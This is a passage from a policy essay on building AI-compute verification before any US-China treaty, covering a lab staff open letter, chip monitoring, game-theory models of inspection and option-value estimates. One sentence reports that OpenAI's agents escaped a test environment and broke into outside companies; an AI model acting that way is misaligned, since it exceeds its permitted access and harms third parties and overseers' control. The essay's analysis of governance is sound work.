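# Building AI verification before a treaty exists: the strategic case, the tools and the timetable

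## What AI verification is and why people want it built now

AI verification is any process that parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence use to check whether the others are complying. The parties could be companies answering to a regulator, but most writing on the subject is about rival states, especially the United States and China. No treaty between those two countries limits advanced AI. Some researchers, and since July 2026 many people at AI companies, argue that governments should develop verification methods anyway, so that a deal is feasible if they ever want one.

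The companies' staff made their case in "Pacing the Frontier", a short open letter of 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories think that AI may soon automate AI research, and that development could then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They write that society may need more time, but that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

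The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count, made on the evening of publication, in which only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

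The letter asks for tools, not a slowdown, which probably explains why so many people from rival firms signed it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the ability to pause rather than an actual pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that Anthropic had said much the same on 4 June. Concern had also grown in the week before the letter, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

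Critics responded at once. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the signatories run these companies and could just stop. Others saw incumbents trying to shut out competitors. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Verification is meant to answer that objection, which US Vice President Vance has also raised. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes his response to a question about pausing dangerous AI development, in which he said that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. The letter never uses the word "verification", but Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, interpreted it as a request for verification in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo has an interest in this reading,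 though it is hard to see how two rivals could pace anything together without some way to check.

### Provers, Verifiers and what they can see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, borrows two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party showing that it complies, and the Verifier is the party checking. In a deal between two states, each plays both roles. Verification ends with a finding about compliance, and responding to a violation is a separate task, called enforcement. Nuclear non-proliferation divides the work in the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and mostly refers apparent violations to states for a response.

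A Verifier does not need certainty either. Baker and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence might be enough. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for "early" and "reliable" warning signs, meaning that the Verifier should be very likely to notice a violation before the violator has gained a meaningful lead.

Verification usually checks compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the calculations done on them. Training makes or changes a model, while inference runs a finished one, as when a chatbot answers a question. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

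A state can do some checking without anyone's permission. Wasil and colleagues list five such methods, which arms controllers call national technical means: satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Their other five methods need cooperation because they depend on inspectors entering data centres, chip factories and AI companies, or on chips with features that report where they are or what they are doing.

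A Verifier can find large data centres unilaterally, but needs the Prover's help to learn what their chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably identify data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling plant is easy to see. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide, and they come from a single open analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. But even a perfect photograph of a known data centre would show its size and very little about what its chips are computing.

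### Why chips

An AI model also depends on data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and sometimes water. Baker and colleagues compare these resources by how specific each one is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, so a thief or a cheat can copy them onto a small drive and hide it. Electricity leaves large traces, but everybody uses it. Researchers are harder to hide than files, but many people can acquire their skills. High-end AI chips do well on both counts because they have few other uses at scale, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them, housed in large buildings that draw a great deal of power.

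The most advanced AI chips also come from very few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines used to print them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of them, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they use. A Verifier who monitors those factories can count new chips as they are made.

Chips already in the world are more of a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Their locations are harder to establish. Epoch AI's catalogue of facilities, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

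Governments care about what AI models can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Algorithms improve each year, so the same amount of compute produces more capable models, and any limit set in FLOP becomes outdated.

### A rule for the United States and China

Suppose the United States and China agree that a developer in either country must declare any training run larger than 10²⁵ FLOP before starting it, and must let the other country monitor the run.

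This is milder than some other proposals, but it goes far beyond what the US and Chinese governments have announced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft US-China agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Two other plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare start licensing at 10²⁵. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

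An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 chips would finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 12 days, and 1,000 chips would need just under four months. A building that holds 1,000 chips would be hard to tell from an ordinary one in satellite images, so neither side could police the rule just by watching for giant data centres.

What, then, would each government need to know about the other? The framework that Baker and colleagues propose starts with confidential declarations: every organisation with a large stock of AI chips reports what it owns and what it uses the chips for. The Verifier then has two jobs. It must establish that the declared uses of compute comply with the rule, and that there are no undeclared uses. (The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly asks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete.)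 Each job splits in two, which gives four questions for Washington to ask about China and for Beijing to ask about the United States:

- **Did the declared work happen as described?** A developer could report a run as half its true size, or train a model and call the work inference, since most chips that do one can do the other.
- **Does the work, truthfully described, obey the rule?** An honest declaration can still reveal a run above the limit that nobody arranged to monitor.
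- **Are the known data centres doing anything else?** Chips that are idle on paper might be training a model.
- **Are there other chips somewhere?** These could sit in one hidden site, or in many small ones working together.

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will pick the weakest. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of detection under the four questions, the chance of catching a well-informed cheat is roughly the smallest of them:

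P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

If three checks are 95% effective and the search for hidden chips is 30% effective, the regime as a whole is about 30% effective. Baker and colleagues note an exception when a cheat spreads small violations over several categories. The search for hidden chips may well be the weakest check, since Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it becomes unworkable first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

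In its other role, as Prover, each government would need to know that the monitoring does not reveal model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), algorithms or military secrets to its rival. Access that proves compliance may also expose secrets or weaknesses, which people in the field call the transparency-security tradeoff. Secrecy matters for the Verifier too. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a Prover who sees the tests in advance can build something that passes them and still defeats their purpose.

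To answer the four questions, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside the AI chips record what the chips do, so that a Verifier can check it confidentially.
2. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors measure physical signs such as power use, while trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work to see whether everything adds up.
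4. Whistleblower programmes give staff a protected way, and a reason, to report violations.
5. Interviews with staff may bring out inconsistencies in a false story.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations with their own sources, with or without the Prover's cooperation.

A full version of any one layer could answer all four questions, so several together would back each other up. The layers are far from equally ready. Baker and colleagues think states could use the last three with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched group of cheats. The first three could provide firmer evidence, but a determined state could probably evade them until engineers make substantial progress.

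### The argument for building before a treaty

Advocates want the tools, trained people, institutions and legal powers in place early, because a state needs all of them to start checking compliance soon after a deal. Together these are called verification capacity. The case for building it now rests on five premises.

1. **Checking widens the set of possible deals.** A government that would never accept a limit on trust might accept one that it can check. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, hold that the political feasibility of an agreement can hinge on this, and Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think that verification could expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries. If what keeps rivals apart is something else, better tools will not bring them together.

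2. **Nobody can improvise it.** Harack expects a reasonably complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less worried, because physical access can often stand in for missing technology. MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that inspectors could begin counting chips almost immediately. How much needs preparing therefore depends on how much intrusion states would put up with.

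3. **Tools built now will fit later AI.** Algorithms are improving, and developers are learning to spread training over many small sites. Equipment designed for the giant data centres of 2026 could end up guarding the wrong thing.

4. **The tools can be ready in time.** Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, plausible within two years. Set beside Harack's "few years", that leaves little or no slack.

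5. **Building them does no serious harm.** Baker and colleagues, who favour the work, warn that careless verification could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They propose guardrails against each, most of which also have yet to face a serious test.

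## How the ability to check widens what rivals can agree on

The case for building verification capacity early starts from the premise that two governments will agree to more if each can check on the other. Political scientists have studied this for decades, mostly in relation to weapons. They usually begin with the bargaining range, the set of possible deals that every party prefers to no deal. Diplomacy cannot help if the range is empty, but the puzzle is why rivals so often fail to reach a deal when it isn't.

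### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the puzzle its standard form. War is costly, so two governments would do better to agree on its likely result and skip the fighting. Suppose two players are dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, and both will prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, A's share in a peaceful deal can lie anywhere between

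p − c_A and p + c_B

The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of fighting.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments still go to war. One is private information. If both players are sure that they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a motive to exaggerate, so neither would believe the other. Sharing the truth can also weaken a state's military position. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could have tried to correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, but that would have made winning harder.

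The other reason is a commitment problem. Both sides would like a deal, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it. An advantage to striking first creates this problem. Suppose that whoever attacks first in the $100 game wins 65% of the time. A surprise attack is now worth $45, so only splits between $45 and $55 will hold, and at 70% the range closes. Both players would still prefer peace to war, but neither could rely on the other to keep the peace. Shifts in power create a similar problem. In 1914 Russia might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that it would not use its growing strength against them in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise was not worth proposing, even apart from the difficulty of monitoring it.

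Under a limit on training runs, each government knows what its own developers are doing but not what the other's are doing. Reliable verification supplies that information. It also makes a promise not to cheat easier to believe, because it exposes cheats. Harack and colleagues compare the situation without verification to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players fail to cooperate even though both would gain from it. But verification cannot stop a government from openly leaving a deal once it has grown stronger.

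### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

Rivals rarely inspect each other, even though checking is useful. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state can always prove it is not arming by letting its rival look everywhere. The paper attributes states' reluctance to do so to the transparency-security tradeoff.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. Under a deal, the monitoring state rewards restraint with better terms on whatever the two are disputing, and withdraws the reward if it catches the other side cheating. Such a deal has to meet two requirements:

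- **Transparency.** Monitoring must be good enough that secret arming is not worth the risk. This sets a floor, which is higher when a state can arm quickly or when success would greatly change the balance of power.
- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming, than keep the deal. This sets a ceiling.

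If the most access a state will accept is less than the least needed to detect cheating, no level of access will work. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm and both are monitored, as they would be in a deal between the United States and China.

Sometimes spies and satellites reveal enough to detect cheating, and states can then make a deal without inspections. Otherwise they need inspections, and will accept them only if inspectors can see enough to detect cheating without learning so much that they endanger the inspected state's security. Coe and Vaynman prove that if access revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond.

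They test the theory on three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the work. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how far its military stocks had run down.

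By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's work, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

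The third case, which ended better, began in the early 1980s, when the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to visit any missile-related site in either superpower at any time. It then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provided for more limited inspections. For one Soviet missile factory, the US devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

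Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for variety, not at random, and they judge the severity of the tradeoff largely by what leaders said about it. Knowing how each case turned out could therefore have influenced their judgments. Still, the INF case suggests that the danger of giving inspectors access is partly a matter of belief. Soviet leaders accepted inspections after deciding that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

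### Technologies that look the same in civilian use

Some technologies make the tradeoff much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts them by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and when it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If a technology is highly integrated, a close look will reveal many secrets unrelated to the deal.

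Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. They call the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration, the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only arms control treaty they find for technologies in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so states could admit inspectors without exposing much else.

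Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets during the 1960s and early 1970s. A proposed US-Soviet freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger, and the superpowers agreed to limit missiles without requiring inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this success, whereas Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the change in the rockets. On either account, what states could verify changed between 1964 and 1972.

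Vaynman and Volpe think attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because they expect military AI to differ from civilian AI only in its code, and both armed forces and businesses to use AI almost everywhere. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI rather than whether they possess it, though they accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

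Their argument is strong against limits on AI in weapons, and Harack and colleagues also rate detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as very hard to verify. It has less force against a rule on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. That rule would cover military and civilian developers alike, so an inspector would need to distinguish large runs from small ones but could ignore their purpose. Integration would still be a problem because one data centre may serve both a commercial laboratory and an intelligence agency. The historical data offer little direct help with chips because Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, although they expect that most of the technologies they excluded would also be highly integrated and hard to distinguish. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the computing clusters used for frontier AI somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology,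 which seems about right.

### A worked example

A small model shows how the floor and the ceiling interact. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Two states are considering the rule on large training runs. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both hold back and 3 if both race. A state that cheats gets 10 if it escapes detection and 2 if it is caught, which happens with probability q. Better detection requires more access, which exposes secrets and lowers each side's payoff by kq, where k is how harmful access is. A state takes this loss whether it complies or cheats, since the inspectors see its secrets in both cases.

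A state that complies gets 6 − kq. A state that cheats can expect

2q + 10(1 − q) − kq = 10 − 8q − kq

Access lowers the payoff by the same amount whether a side complies or cheats, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 6 ≥ 10 − 8q, so the floor for q is 0.5.

Each state must also prefer the deal to a race. That requires 6 − kq ≥ 3, which puts a ceiling of 3/k on q. The ceiling falls as access becomes more harmful. With k = 8 it is 0.375, which is below the floor of 0.5, so no deal is possible. With k = 4 it is 0.75, so deals are possible for q from 0.5 to 0.75. With k = 2, any q from 0.5 up works.

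Now suppose one state is ahead and expects to get 5 from racing instead of 3. It then gains only 1 from mutual restraint, before subtracting what it loses by giving access, and its ceiling drops to 1/k. The state that is behind would still accept everything it accepted before, but both states have to agree, so the leading state's lower ceiling limits the deal.

| Harm from access (k) | Workable q if racing pays both sides 3 | Workable q if racing pays the leader 5 |
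|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.75 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 only |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

Verification tools can therefore help by raising q or by lowering k. When rivals have a lot to hide, lowering k may matter more. At k = 8, better detection alone cannot produce a deal. If q rises to 0.9, neither side would want to cheat, but the deal would be worth 6 − 7.2 = −1.2 to each, so neither would sign it. Halving k makes a range of deals possible. Similarly, if k = 4 and the leader gets 5 from racing, no level of detection is enough until k falls to 2.

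This holds only if detection can reach the floor. If the search for hidden chips works only 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, q is about 0.3, and cheating is worthwhile even if access does no harm.

The INF sensor lowered k by revealing one fact about each missile and hiding the rest. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants AI verification to have it too. Monitoring channels should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Daley regards it as conjecture that this could work against a hostile state, and warns that better analysis of monitoring data can also make access more harmful. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. One scheme they describe would put special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and send sensitive data to a separate facility, verified by both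 sides, that can analyse the data without revealing them.

The model makes two important simplifications. It assumes that harm rises smoothly with detection, but in Iraq the harm was concentrated in a few places, such as the palaces where Saddam lived. It also assumes that both states have the same k, but in the Cold War the more open United States tended to favour inspections while the Soviet Union tended to resist them. If China has more to lose from access than the United States does, its higher k will set the ceiling for both.

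### Catching a violation in time

Speed matters as well as reliability. Daley writes that if a Verifier discovers a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the regime "provides information, not a warning". The Verifier cannot make the rival forget how to build the model, and the copies may be anywhere. In the worked example, q should therefore count only the violations that the Verifier finds in time.

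This standard is hard to meet. Navies between the wars had years to notice a battleship being built, but 10,000 chips could finish a run at the limit in about 12 days. An inspector who visited on one random day each month would have at most a 40% chance of arriving during the run, which is below the 50% floor even if the inspector never misses anything on site. A slower run on 1,000 chips would give the inspector several chances, but the Verifier would first have to find the building.

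Daley therefore asks for checks that run continuously or during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that escalate, such as tighter inspections or a loss of market access. Penalties would also allow late discovery to help deter cheating. Suppose the Verifier is certain to find out eventually, and sanctions then reduce the gain from a successful run from 10 to 8. Complying is then at least as good as cheating when 6 ≥ 8 − 6q, so the minimum q falls from one half to one third.

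### More things to trade

So far the two states have bargained only over whether to hold back, but real negotiations usually involve more. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can link one issue to another or compensate each other in money or goods. In the worked example, a leader who gets 5 from racing will accept only q = 0.5 when k = 2, which leaves no room for error. If the other state pays the leader 1, every q from 0.5 up becomes acceptable to both.

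Harack and colleagues distinguish five types of agreement that could form parts of such a package. States could transfer knowledge, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources for a shared project, prepare for emergencies, or regulate how AI is developed and used. Adding these to a limit on training gives negotiators more combinations to try, but some types are much easier to verify than others. Harack and colleagues think states could verify a pooled project today, but would need up to five years of serious work before they could verify rules about computations in data centres.

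Transfers of chips or knowledge are awkward as compensation, because the sender has to trust the recipient not to misuse them. Fearon describes a similar problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A government that hands over advanced chips to secure a deal may likewise strengthen its rival for the next round of bargaining.

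It is also unclear who should compensate whom. The leader may want a payment for giving up a race it expects to win, while the state behind may want one for agreeing to stay behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose such a deal is worth only 4 to China instead of 6. The floor then rises to 0.75 and China's ceiling falls to 1/k, so even k = 2 is too high. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle trade. If the threat lowered the value China expects from racing to 2, down from 3, China's ceiling would double to 2/k. A threat can therefore partly replace a payment, although it may also make the two governments less willing to admit each other's inspectors.

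### When a lead is decisive

If the leader's payoff from racing rises to 7, the leader prefers to race at every k, including zero, because mutual restraint is worth at most 6. Even perfect verification that revealed no secrets would not change that. Daley raises the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI would bring a lasting and decisive advantage. The leader would then have no incentive to take part in monitoring, however much the state behind might welcome it.

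This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's result that a deal is always possible when access does no harm, because their states can divide the savings from a deal in any proportion. In the worked example, restraint is worth 12 in total and a race only 10, with 7 going to the leader and 3 to the state behind. If the state behind paid the leader somewhere between 1 and 3, both would be better off than in a race. Some payment would be enough unless the leader expected more than 9 from racing.

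In theory, then, a decisive lead leaves room for a deal more often than Daley's objection suggests, but it is hard to think of any compensation that a government would accept in place of lasting military dominance. The trailing state would also have to keep compensating the leader after catching up, and the leader would have little reason to believe that it would. This is the commitment problem again, which better chip monitoring does not solve.

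Whether the leader will accept a deal depends partly on how sure it is of winning. According to an essay published by Lawfare, the winner of an AI race might gain unassailable military dominance, but coming second could mean annihilation if war followed. If the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −4, racing at even odds is worth 3 to each side, as in the first version of the example. A state with a 64% chance of winning values the race at 5, and above 71% it prefers racing to any deal without compensation. Daley also thinks mutual monitoring is most plausible while neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last.

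Both governments might think they are past that 71%. As in 1904, two rivals' estimates of their own chances can add up to more than 100%, and each would then turn down a deal that at least one of them should want. Declaring their chips and training runs to each other could correct the mistake by showing each government how far the other has got. But a government that is hiding that it is behind has the same reason to refuse as Britain had with its empty cupboard.

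## What it is worth to have the choice of a deal later

A government that expects to win the AI race, or has something to hide, may reject any limit on AI today. It could still change its mind in two years, after an accident at home or a surprise from its rival's laboratories. Option value is the value of being able to choose something later, whether or not one ever does. This value is the main reason to pay for verification capacity while no deal is in sight.

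Economists took the idea from finance. A call option gives an investor the right to buy a share at a fixed price within a set period. The investor pays for that right up front, buys the share if its price rises, and otherwise loses only the payment. *Investment Opportunities as Real Options* (Luehrman, 1998) compares a company's investment opportunities to call options, because the company may acquire an asset but does not have to.

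With verification, the up-front payment is the cost of research, equipment and trained staff. A government uses the option by signing a deal, which requires it to give up some AI development and some secrecy. Until it signs, it has promised nothing. If no deal ever comes, the losses are what the government spent on the programme and any harm the work did.

Suppose a government thinks a limit on training runs is equally likely to gain it 100 or lose it 100. Committing now is worth nothing on average, but waiting to find out and signing only if the limit would be a gain is worth 50 on average. If the possible gain and loss both double, so does the value of being able to choose. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a reason to keep the choice open, but the government may not have that choice later unless there is some way to check compliance.

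The comparison with finance is imperfect because an investor can exercise a call option alone, while both governments must want a treaty at the same time. Verification capacity also decays as staff leave and chips change, so somebody has to keep paying for it.

People at AI companies already talk in these terms. The July letter refers to "the option to buy time". In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The company went further than the letter, saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

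### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, develop the idea into a strategy for governments. Their April essay advises against heavy regulation for now, but urges governments to build the ability to regulate well in case they need to. The argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
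2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with such large effects, and with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

The fourth assumption explains why preparation is urgent. If governments start building capacity only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, Winter and Bullock write, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure channels for information and drafting flexible legal powers take years. Institutions are also slow to recognise exponential trends. For over a decade the International Energy Agency predicted that solar power would level off or decline, while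 the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. Winter and Bullock expect that in an emergency an unprepared government would act late and clumsily, with harsher rules than a well-informed government would need.

Much of what they recommend would take little effort. They want reporting rules, whistleblower protections, model testing, better security at AI laboratories and faster hiring of technical experts. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

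All of this concerns domestic regulation. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier AI development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future. Extending their argument to treaty verification is therefore an inference that they do not draw.

Parts of the argument carry over to a treaty. Whistleblower protections and reports on large training runs would help a treaty's inspectors as well as a national regulator, and diplomats also face uncertainty and slow institutions. But the third assumption doesn't carry over, because domestic oversight of AI may be inevitable sooner or later, while a treaty with a rival is not. Winter and Bullock also chose policies that would put only negligible burdens on AI companies, and foreign inspectors in data centres would probably be a greater burden.

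### When a programme breaks even

Winter and Bullock set almost no limit on the money, effort or political capital that governments should spend on this kind of preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, success must be worth 20,000 times the cost, or £6 trillion for a £300 million programme. A good transition to transformative AI might well be worth that much, but a single policy would deliver only part of it, and they do not estimate how large a part.

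For verification, it helps to write out each step between the spending and the benefit:

gain = (chance of a political window) × (rise in the chance that tools are usable then) × (chance that a deal follows) × (value of the deal) − cost − expected harm

A political window is a period, perhaps short, in which governments are willing to make a deal that they would normally refuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one opens while the tools would still be useful. The programme raises the chance that they are usable by then from 20% to 50%, and if they are, the governments reach a deal half the time. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. They give

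0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.015

The programme raises the chance of a deal by 1.5 percentage points. If it costs £300 million, it breaks even, before counting any harm, when a deal is worth £20 billion (£300 million ÷ 0.015). That is about 0.02% of the world economy's annual output. Anyone who believes a deal would noticeably reduce the risk of a catastrophe should value it at far more.

The programme's potential harm is a separate consideration because it does not depend on whether a chance to make a deal arises. A leaked chip design, for example, would do damage even if nobody ever signed a treaty. If a deal is worth £100 billion, the programme's expected benefit is £1.5 billion, or £1.2 billion after costs. A 1% chance of causing £120 billion of harm would cancel that net benefit.

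### Which input matters most

Halving any one of the three probabilities in the formula doubles the value that a deal must have, but the guesses for some could be further off than for others. This table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are also illustrative.

| Input | First guess | Range | Value of a deal needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a political window | 10% | 2% to 30% | £100 billion to £7 billion |
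| Rise in the chance that tools are usable | 30 points | 3 to 60 points | £200 billion to £10 billion |
| Chance that a deal follows | 50% | 10% to 80% | £100 billion to £13 billion |
| Cost of the programme | £300 million | £1 billion to £100 million | £67 billion to £7 billion |

Opinions about the value of a deal differ far more than this. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone would put it in the trillions at least, while Winter and Bullock would presumably assign a negative value to a ban on frontier development. Anyone who agrees with them would see making such a ban easier to reach as a harm. The value of the deal is therefore the most important input, and whether it is positive has to be settled before its size.

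The option is valuable because governments can refuse bad deals, but they can also misjudge them. In a shorter restatement of the essay, Bullock (2026) concedes that regulators with new powers might use them badly or too soon. Suppose that nine out of ten deals that governments would sign are worth £100 billion each, and the tenth does £500 billion of damage. The average is £40 billion, which is still above the £20 billion threshold. If two in ten are that bad, the average falls to minus £20 billion.

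Of these probabilities, the increase in the chance that the tools are ready because of an early programme deserves the closest look. That increase could be close to zero if the tools fail or arrive too late, or if they would have been ready anyway because someone else would have built them or engineers could improvise them once a window opened. A long window would make improvising easier and an early programme less valuable.

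The formula also assumes that there would be no deal without the tools. Scher and Thiergart's view that physical access can often replace missing technology suggests that there could be. If governments in a political window would reach a deal 20% of the time by relying on intrusive inspections, the tools add 30 percentage points instead of 50. The product falls to 0.009, and a deal must be worth £33 billion.

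However, tested tools might make governments more willing to negotiate, which would strengthen the case for the programme. If this raised the chance of a window from 10% to 12%, the chance of a deal would be 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01 without the programme and 0.12 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.03 with it, and the break-even value would drop to £15 billion. How far either correction applies depends on whether political will or working tools are scarcer.

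### The case for waiting

A programme can pass the break-even test and still be worth postponing. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that the rule taught in business schools, to invest when the expected benefits at least equal the cost, is wrong if a company cannot get its money back and can invest later.

Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price has gone up, has an expected profit of $386 in today's money. The company should wait, even though building now would be profitable, because the freedom to decide next year is worth $86.

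*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found that the value of waiting can be significant when costs and benefits change continuously. *The new option view of investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) presents the option approach as a correction to orthodox investment theory.

The same reasoning applies to verification. Most of the spending can't be recovered, since few buyers would want a device designed to monitor a superseded chip. Waiting would also reveal more about how developers will train future models and how the two governments will get on. Building early keeps open the option of a deal but gives up some freedom to decide later what to build, and more uncertainty makes both more valuable.

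This objection is much stronger against some spending than against the rest. Suppose it costs £3 billion to fit checking devices to existing data centres. They would make a deal worth £500 billion 1.5 percentage points likelier, a benefit of £7.5 billion, but only if developers go on training models in large data centres. The odds of that are even, and a year's wait would settle it. Ignoring interest,

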